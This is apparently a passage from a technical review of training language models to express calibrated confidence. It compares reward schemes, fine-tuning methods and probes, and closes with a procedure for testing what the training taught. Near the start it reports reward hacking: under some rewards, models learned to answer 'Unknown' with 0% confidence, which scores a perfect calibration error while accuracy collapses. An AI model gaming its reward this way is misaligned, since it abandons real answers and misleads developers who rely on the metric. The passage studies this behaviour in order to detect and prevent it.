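| Reward | An honest attempt pays if $p$ is above | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
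| RLCR | 0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR, squared error doubled | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic penalty | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier part alone | Never | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Some models had learned to reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A developer watching only ECE might miss this, because a model that gets every answer wrong with 0% confidence has an ECE of zero.

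The theory identifies when a model has an incentive to cheat, but it doesn't predict when the model will do so. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard questions that the model got right only a third of the time. On a second set, accuracy fell to zero at every level of difficulty. Damani and colleagues had tried some unsafe rewards without seeing clear evidence of hacking. Tan and colleagues do not settle why the results differ.

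Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. Training with one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe lowered accuracy on the easier problems in the second mathematics set from 53% to 33%. The proof concerns the behaviour that earns the most reward, which training may not reach. A developer should therefore plot accuracy by difficulty throughout training and compare it with accuracy in a run on the ordinary reward.

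### Logarithmic rewards and cautious ones

Squared error hardly distinguishes between high confidences. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.98 at 99% confidence and 0.998 at 99.9%. A logarithmic reward gives $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence, so the penalties for the same two errors are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic reward therefore suits a system whose users act on very high confidence, such as one that checks drug doses. However, a single wrong answer stated with 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty, so developers have to keep the stated confidence slightly above 0% and slightly below 100%.

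Used alone, the logarithmic reward encourages the same cheating as the Brier part. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by fixing the model's answer before the model states its confidence, and rewarding only the confidence. The model therefore can't change its answer to make its confidence look better.

Training Llama-3-8B to state its confidence from 0 to 10 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, reduced its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%. The trained model's single short statement of confidence did better than agreement among repeated samples or a trained probe, which each had an AUROC of 0.82 on the same questions. Four other small models had similarly large gains in AUROC, but their calibration was less consistent. For example, Qwen2.5-3B ended with an AUROC of 0.91 and an ECE of 0.15, though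 a developer could remove much of that error by recalibrating.

The two experiments used different questions, and HotpotQA with missing paragraphs may be harder to judge, so the difference between 0.86 and 0.69 doesn't show that a logarithmic reward trains discrimination better than a quadratic one. When the answers are held fixed, the model learns to grade its answers but not to improve them. A scale with steps of ten percentage points also can't express the difference between 99% and 99.9%, where a logarithmic reward is most useful.

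Rewards that encourage the same ideal behaviour can still push an imperfectly trained model in different directions. Tan and colleagues built a series of rewards that are all highest when a model reports its confidence honestly. Some penalise overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and others do the reverse. In most of their tests, models were less overconfident when trained with rewards that penalised overstatement more heavily. A developer might reasonably choose such a reward for medical questions.

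Lee and Lee's RL-ARC goes further by giving the most reward to a model that slightly understates its confidence, though they don't present it that way. Their model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, they penalise any gap between the two confidences, and when it is wrong, they penalise confidence in the reasoning. If both penalties have a weight of 1, algebra shows that a model with a 50% chance of being right earns its highest average reward by stating 40% confidence in its answer. RL-ARC still improved calibration over RLCR in their tests, probably because the models remained overconfident and needed to lower their stated confidence. It also raised Qwen3-8B's AUROC on mathematics from 0.76 to 0.83. A model that fully learned to maximise this reward would need its stated confidence adjusted upwards.

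### Penalties tied to a threshold

A simpler approach rewards the decision to answer. In a framework that Adam Kalai and colleagues published in 2026, which Tan and colleagues restate, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. Answering has a positive average reward when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

and this holds exactly when $p$ is above $t$. A threshold of 50% means losing 1 point for an error, 75% means losing 3, and 90% means losing 9.

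The penalty can be based directly on the user's losses. A wrong year wastes twice as much of the travel writer's time as a right one saves, so the penalty is 2 and the threshold is 67%, as in the earlier rule for systems that can't hedge.

A model trained with one fixed confidence threshold learns only whether an answer falls above or below it. Training doesn't reward the model for treating an answer at 68% confidence differently from one at 99%, and the user sees both as plain statements. If the developer varies the threshold and states it in the question, the model has to learn something closer to a full confidence scale, since it may need to give an answer when the threshold is 50% but withhold the same answer when the threshold is 75%.

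Taken to its limit, this idea leads back to RLCR. Imagine that stating a confidence of $c$ enters the model in a separate quiz for every threshold, and that it answers in the quizzes with thresholds below $c$ and declines in the others. If a quiz with threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, the total reward for a right answer is

$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

and for a wrong one it is

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

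These are RLCR's two rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that other positive weights also give safe rewards, as long as the integral for right answers is finite. A developer who knows which thresholds matter to users can therefore give those thresholds more weight and still get a confidence figure for each answer.

In Lee and Lee's comparison, a method from this family was slightly worse than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones in mathematics. Its AUROC was 0.50 compared with RLCR's 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.71 compared with 0.76 for Qwen3-8B. That version combined confidences from different points in the model's reasoning, so the difference is weak evidence about thresholds themselves.

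A different objection, from Burns (2025) in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, is that such penalties ignore how a model distributes the rest of its belief. Suppose two models each put 40% probability on the right year. The first puts the remaining 60% on a single wrong year, and the second puts it on "I don't know". If both happen to give the right year, they earn the same score, even though the first is seriously misinformed and the second merely ignorant.

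### Several answers, each with a probability

A model that gives one answer with 60% confidence doesn't tell the user which other answers might be right. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. For the bridge, an ideal reply would give 1931 at 60%, 1934 at 30% and 1928 at 10%.

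This worked well on medical cases in which several diagnoses could fit the symptoms. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the first diagnosis was 0.01, about the same as for a model trained to give one answer with its confidence. The lists covered more of the plausible diagnoses than three separate samples from that model did, with less than half as much text. However, the first diagnosis was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so a user who reads only the first diagnosis would be worse off.

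On hard HotpotQA questions, fewer than 30% of the model's three-answer lists contained the right answer, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. Instead, the model tended to make them add up to 100%, as if the right answer had to be on the list. The first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model.

Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency from earlier training, which the model didn't explore enough to lose. The reward may also have penalized overconfidence too lightly. If three answers each have a 10% chance of being right and the model gives each 33%, the average penalty is only 0.05. For a single answer with a 30% chance, stated with 100% confidence, the penalty would be 0.49. Adding a fourth entry for "none of these" might help, because the model's confidences could then total 100% and still be honest.

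For a numerical forecast, a developer can use the Winkler score with its sign reversed as the reward. This reward needs no separate term for accuracy, because a better-informed model can score higher by giving a narrower range. Rewarding a model whenever its range contained the outcome would instead train it to give enormous ranges. As in evaluation, scoring the logarithms of quantities keeps the largest ones from dominating the result. The Winkler score trains only the two ends of the range, so the model could put its central estimate anywhere between them. The reward that Park and colleagues built from the CRPS avoids this problem by scoring a whole set of sampled forecasts.

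### Fine-tuning on hedges that match the samples

All these rewards need to know which answers were right. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do without that information, because they teach the model to report how much its own answers vary:

1. They sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, they compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
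3. They translate that share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%.
4. A second model rewrites the answer to include the phrase.
5. They fine-tune the original model on the rewritten answers.

After fine-tuning, the model hedges on its first attempt, without the computation that sampling requires. Preparing the data from 5,654 questions took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took 2.5 hours on one processor.

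For OLMo2 13B, an open model, the faithfulness score (cMFG) on obscure factual questions rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the original model to express uncertainty gave a score of 0.58. The score was almost as high on two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A version that predicted a number instead of choosing a phrase scored 0.81.

The 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that the fifty-fifty guesser described earlier could get. OLMo2 used all nine phrases on the scale, but a rank correlation would have shown better whether it hedged more on the answers that were more likely to be wrong.

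Some phrases for expressing low confidence could mislead readers. Eikema and colleagues use "impossible" for answers that at most a tenth of the other samples support. The tuned model used that word in 34% of its replies and "almost impossible" in another 20%. Asked who directed Two of Us, it replied, "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". The model is uncertain and has no evidence against Michell, but a reader could easily take the sentence as a denial. At that level of confidence, the system should decline to answer or say that it is guessing. Eikema and colleagues got a slightly higher score with a different set of phrases, so a developer can change the wording without losing the benefit.

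Like sampling, the method can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Eikema and colleagues accept this because they want the model to report its beliefs, and they leave correcting those beliefs to other training.

A developer with graded answers can reduce the problem by using recalibrated confidence instead of raw agreement in step 2. Arslan Chaudhry and colleagues did something similar in 2024, when they fine-tuned models on hedges chosen according to each answer's estimated probability of being correct.

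## Testing what a trained model has learned

A model's hedges may score much better on the developer's test after training, but the score doesn't show what the model learned. Suppose a model trained on questions about minor bridges starts to write "probably" before the opening years. It may have learned to detect when its own answers conflict, that obscure place names call for a "probably", or just that good answers contain the word more often. If the model used to be overconfident, any of these would lower its expected calibration error (ECE). But a model that relies on place names will hedge about an obscure bridge whose opening year it always gets right, and will repeat a popular misconception about the Eiffel Tower without hedging.

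### Cues in the question

A classifier that sees only the question can often predict whether a language model will answer it correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) built one on a text model with 22.7 million parameters, far too small to contain most of the answers. It predicted Llama 3 8B's errors with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. Useful cues include the question's subject, since a model may be better at science than at history, and its form, since a yes-or-no question is easy to guess.

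On one of these datasets, a probe that read Llama's activations scored 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the question-only classifier. When Seo and colleagues tested both on subjects missing from the training data, the probe fell to 0.70 and the classifier to 0.58. Most of the probe's original score therefore came from the subject matter. But its lead over the classifier roughly doubled, so it also picked up something about the model itself.

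Another model's activations can be nearly as useful as a model's own for predicting whether it will answer correctly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to make this prediction from either the model's own activations or those of a different model shown the same question. On full test sets, a model's own activations mostly gave no advantage. The three models in the main comparison were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so the activations of any of them could show which questions were hard. On questions that one model got right and the other wrong, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

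Selecting those questions puts the other model at a disadvantage, because the first model is wrong whenever the other model's activations indicate success. Some of the 5% may come from this. But the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, so the advantage on factual questions is probably at least partly real.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what such training teaches. They used ten small open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions: science with four or ten options, medicine with four, and arithmetic with four or ten. The models answered without reasoning first. The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. They defined consistency as

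$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. $C$ is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

They then trained adapters and a linear probe to predict accuracy from the question, before the model answered it. They tested these on whole subjects left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. On these subjects, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the trained probe. Part of the improvement could come from reading confidence from a probe instead of asking the model for a percentage.

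What the trained confidence followed depended on the questions. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On average across the ten models, the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher on science and medicine, and the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

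The likely reason is that the arithmetic test was close to the training data. The test used multiplication by a single digit, and the models had trained on multiplication by larger numbers and addition with a single digit. When Yax and colleagues gave the arithmetic-trained models science and medical questions, confidence also followed consistency. Across all the test questions, confidence matched accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions became less similar to the training questions.

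The order of learning fits this account. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On science and medicine, confidence later matched accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to new subjects. Yax and colleagues compare the model at this later stage to an outside observer who has seen it answer many similar questions and learned what it is good at.

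The researchers also moved the probe to the middle of the network to check whether it was just copying the answer probabilities, which the model computes from its last layer. Confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, but the preference for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared, falling from 0.27 to 0.02.

### Why consistent errors stay unmarked

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. Its consistency is 0.88 in both cases, so confidence that follows consistency is high even when the favoured option is wrong.

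Yax and colleagues plotted confidence against accuracy and found a U-shape. Confidence was high where the model reliably chose the right option, often high where it reliably chose a wrong one, and lower in between. On the medical questions, confidence never fell below the chance level of 25%, although accuracy often did.

A floor at chance is expected if the probe can detect how concentrated the probabilities are but not whether they are on the right option. Evenly spread probabilities give an accuracy of exactly 25%, and for a reasonably competent model, accuracy rises on average as the probabilities become more concentrated. This consistency is then the best available predictor of accuracy, so a probe trained to predict accuracy learns to measure consistency. It may therefore be unable to distinguish a wrong year for the bridge from the right one if the wrong year is firmly fixed in the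 weights.

Graded answers from the same subject can reveal such errors, but those from other subjects apparently don't help much. The models in this study were small and answered without reasoning. A larger model that reasons first might detect that a wrong year conflicts with something else it has written.

### Habits that survive training

Reasoning models tend strongly to state high confidence even before confidence training begins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale.

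Reinforcement learning corrects this habit slowly because it can only reward figures the model actually states. If the model states figure $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that figure earns an average reward $u_i$, the push on it (the gradient for its logit) is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $J$ is the average reward over all the figures. Suppose the chance of being right is 40%, and the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 40% in the other one. With a squared-error reward, the push towards 40% is 0.003. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

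Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, with a method called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each question and set the target confidence for each response halfway between the share of responses that are correct and that response's own score, which is 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are correct, the target is 80% for a correct one and 30% for a wrong one. They use equal numbers of examples for each target value so that training covers the whole confidence scale. They train the model to imitate reasoning only from correct responses.

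The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over eight mathematical benchmarks and eight on other subjects:

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

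Training with CalibSFT alone clearly taught the model to sound less sure. On other subjects, it nearly halved the model's expected calibration error (ECE), but the model's confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The paper reports that RLCR alone lowered ECE during training without raising AUROC, but in its benchmark averages RLCR did raise AUROC on both groups of subjects. Even the combined method is weak outside mathematics. Its Brier score there was 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.248 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy of 46% as its confidence every time.

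### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The right training target depends on where in its response the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. If six of ten attempts at a question succeed, the target before reasoning is 60% in all ten. The target after answering is 100% in the six correct attempts and 0% in the four wrong ones.

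On a set of mathematics problems, this method gave a 7-billion-parameter model an expected calibration error (ECE) 52.5% lower than the best method that uses a single confidence figure, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The difference between the two confidence figures also shows how reasoning changed the model's confidence.

If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, its ideal confidence before reasoning is 60%, whether it is trained with squared error on individual results or on the success rate. The success rate is just less noisy, though Finlay and colleagues consider individual results the wrong target at this stage. The choice matters more after the model has answered, because giving right and wrong attempts the same 60% target would discourage it from telling them apart.

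A model can also express uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares stating a confidence figure at the end with writing a marker whenever a step seems unreliable. The reward for the final figure is a different form of the one used in RLCR. Training with it cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, with accuracy almost unchanged at 36%. Stating 36% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model also learned to tell which of its answers were more likely to be correct.

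A right answer earns 5 points without the uncertainty marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer loses 2 points without the marker and earns 0 with it. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, it scores higher on average by using the marker when $3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p)$, or when $p$ is below about 57%. The marker therefore gives a yes-or-no warning at a fixed threshold.

After this training, the system sent 88% of its wrong answers to a search tool, compared with 15% before. Part of this increase came from a probe that decided whether each marker should trigger a search. Across six datasets, the marker appeared in 59% of wrong answers, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but much of that gain may be due to better formatting, since the share of responses with a properly formatted final answer rose from 59% to almost 100%.

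The two signals worked about equally well as triggers for search. In a test on 2,500 questions, using the final confidence figure led to searches on 48% of questions and exact answers on 41.6%. Using the marker led to searches on 61% and exact answers on 40.9%. Always searching gave exact answers on 28.4%, but the model in that comparison had not had the confidence training. A final figure suits a user deciding whether to trust an answer, while a marker suits a system that can still look up the doubtful step.

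### When the model's knowledge changes

Confidence training done on one version of a model may not fit the next. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models, using versions saved during initial training. They trained confidence estimators on early versions and applied them to later ones. They reported separate results for questions that one later version got right and another got wrong, because confidence should change on these.

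These are the results for Olmo 3 7B on trivia:

| Source of confidence | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, questions whose result changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version's confidence, copied | 0.839 | 0.500 |
| Estimator trained on early versions | 0.880 | 0.748 |
| Probability of the model's own answer | 0.884 | 0.733 |
| Estimator trained on the later versions | 0.890 | 0.795 |

The copied confidence figures contain no information about what the model has learned since, yet their AUROC on all questions is 0.839. Most questions are easy or hard for every version, so using out-of-date figures barely lowers the score on an ordinary test. For the larger Olmo 3 32B, the estimator trained on early versions reached only 0.688 on the changed questions, slightly below the 0.712 from always trusting the later version.

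Training one estimator on several early versions sometimes helped. It raised AUROC on the changed questions from 0.642 to 0.806 for another model, Marin 8B, but made no difference for Olmo 3 7B. An estimator trained on one version may fail on another because many different rules fit the first version equally well. When Wang, Hofweber and colleagues trained an estimator with real grades for one version and random grades for the next, it usually failed on the next version but worked as well as before on the first.

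Fixed examples of "I don't know" become outdated for the same reason. Suppose a developer collects 300 questions that a model gets wrong and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. If later training teaches the model 100 of the answers, a third of the examples now train it to withhold facts it could give. The rare names in the questions still predict the "I don't know" label even where the model has learned the answer, so the old examples push the model towards relying on the names instead of on what it knows.

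The developer can avoid this by grading the current model again before reusing the examples. Reinforcement learning does this automatically because it grades new answers throughout training, and Finlay and colleagues recompute their success rates from the current model's attempts. Some datasets use labels that don't depend on what a model knows. Seo and colleagues criticise one that labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model.

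Outdated labels aren't always harmful. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing a cue, such as a hint, would change its answer. The labels described the model's behaviour before training. Where that behaviour had since changed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This worked only when the researchers also trained the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour. The study concerned the influence of cues rather than factual knowledge, so old labels for what a model knows may still work, but they need testing.

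### A test procedure

A developer needs to compare graded answers from the model before and after training. The comparison should also include the original model's confidence after recalibration, since recalibration alone may explain a fall in expected calibration error (ECE).

1. Keep whole subjects out of training, preferably ones on which the model is about as accurate as on the training subjects. If AUROC falls sharply on them, the model has learned its record on familiar topics.
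2. Reword the questions without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing a rare name with a description, and keep the answer fixed. Then keep the question fixed and reword the request for confidence, as in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Large changes in confidence mean that it depends on the wording. The test should also include obscure names with facts the model gets right and famous names with facts it gets wrong, to expose a model that hedges on rare names.
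3. Train a simple classifier on the text of the questions and the same grades. If it predicts errors as well as the model's confidence does, as it did for many early-layer probes in the Qwen2.5 audit, the confidence may reflect only the subject or difficulty of the question.
4. Use another model's confidence to predict the first model's errors. If it does equally well, the trained confidence may reflect only what both models find hard. The questions that just one of them gets right need a separate comparison.
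5. Sample ten answers to each question and keep the questions on which all ten agree. If confidence has an AUROC near 0.5 on these, it can't identify consistent errors. The test needs at least a few dozen such errors, so it should include hard questions.
6. Report ECE, AUROC and resolution for each subject separately. If ECE falls but AUROC and resolution don't rise, the model has only learned to sound less sure.

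Pooling the subjects in the last test can hide a complete failure to separate right answers from wrong ones within each subject. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 geography questions and 30 of 100 tax law questions, and states 90% confidence in every geography answer and 30% in every tax answer. Its ECE is zero, its pooled AUROC is 0.81 and its pooled resolution is 0.09. Within each subject, AUROC is 0.5 and resolution is zero, so someone who asks only about tax law can't tell which answers to check.

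Subjects with few answers need wide confidence bins, because chance differences in accuracy between bins can be mistaken for resolution. With 100 answers at 70% accuracy split into ten equal bins, chance alone produces a resolution of about 0.019.

If the model does no better than the question-only classifier or the other model, an outside predictor may be enough. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) recommends training one on past results and recalibrating it. But Wang, Hofweber and colleagues got mixed results when they tested that paper's predictor, which is based on Qwen3-8B. It matched the best estimator on Olmo 3 7B but fell behind on the two stronger models, whose answers it was less able to check.

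The developer should repeat the tests after every update that changes what the model knows and report AUROC separately for the questions whose result changed between versions.
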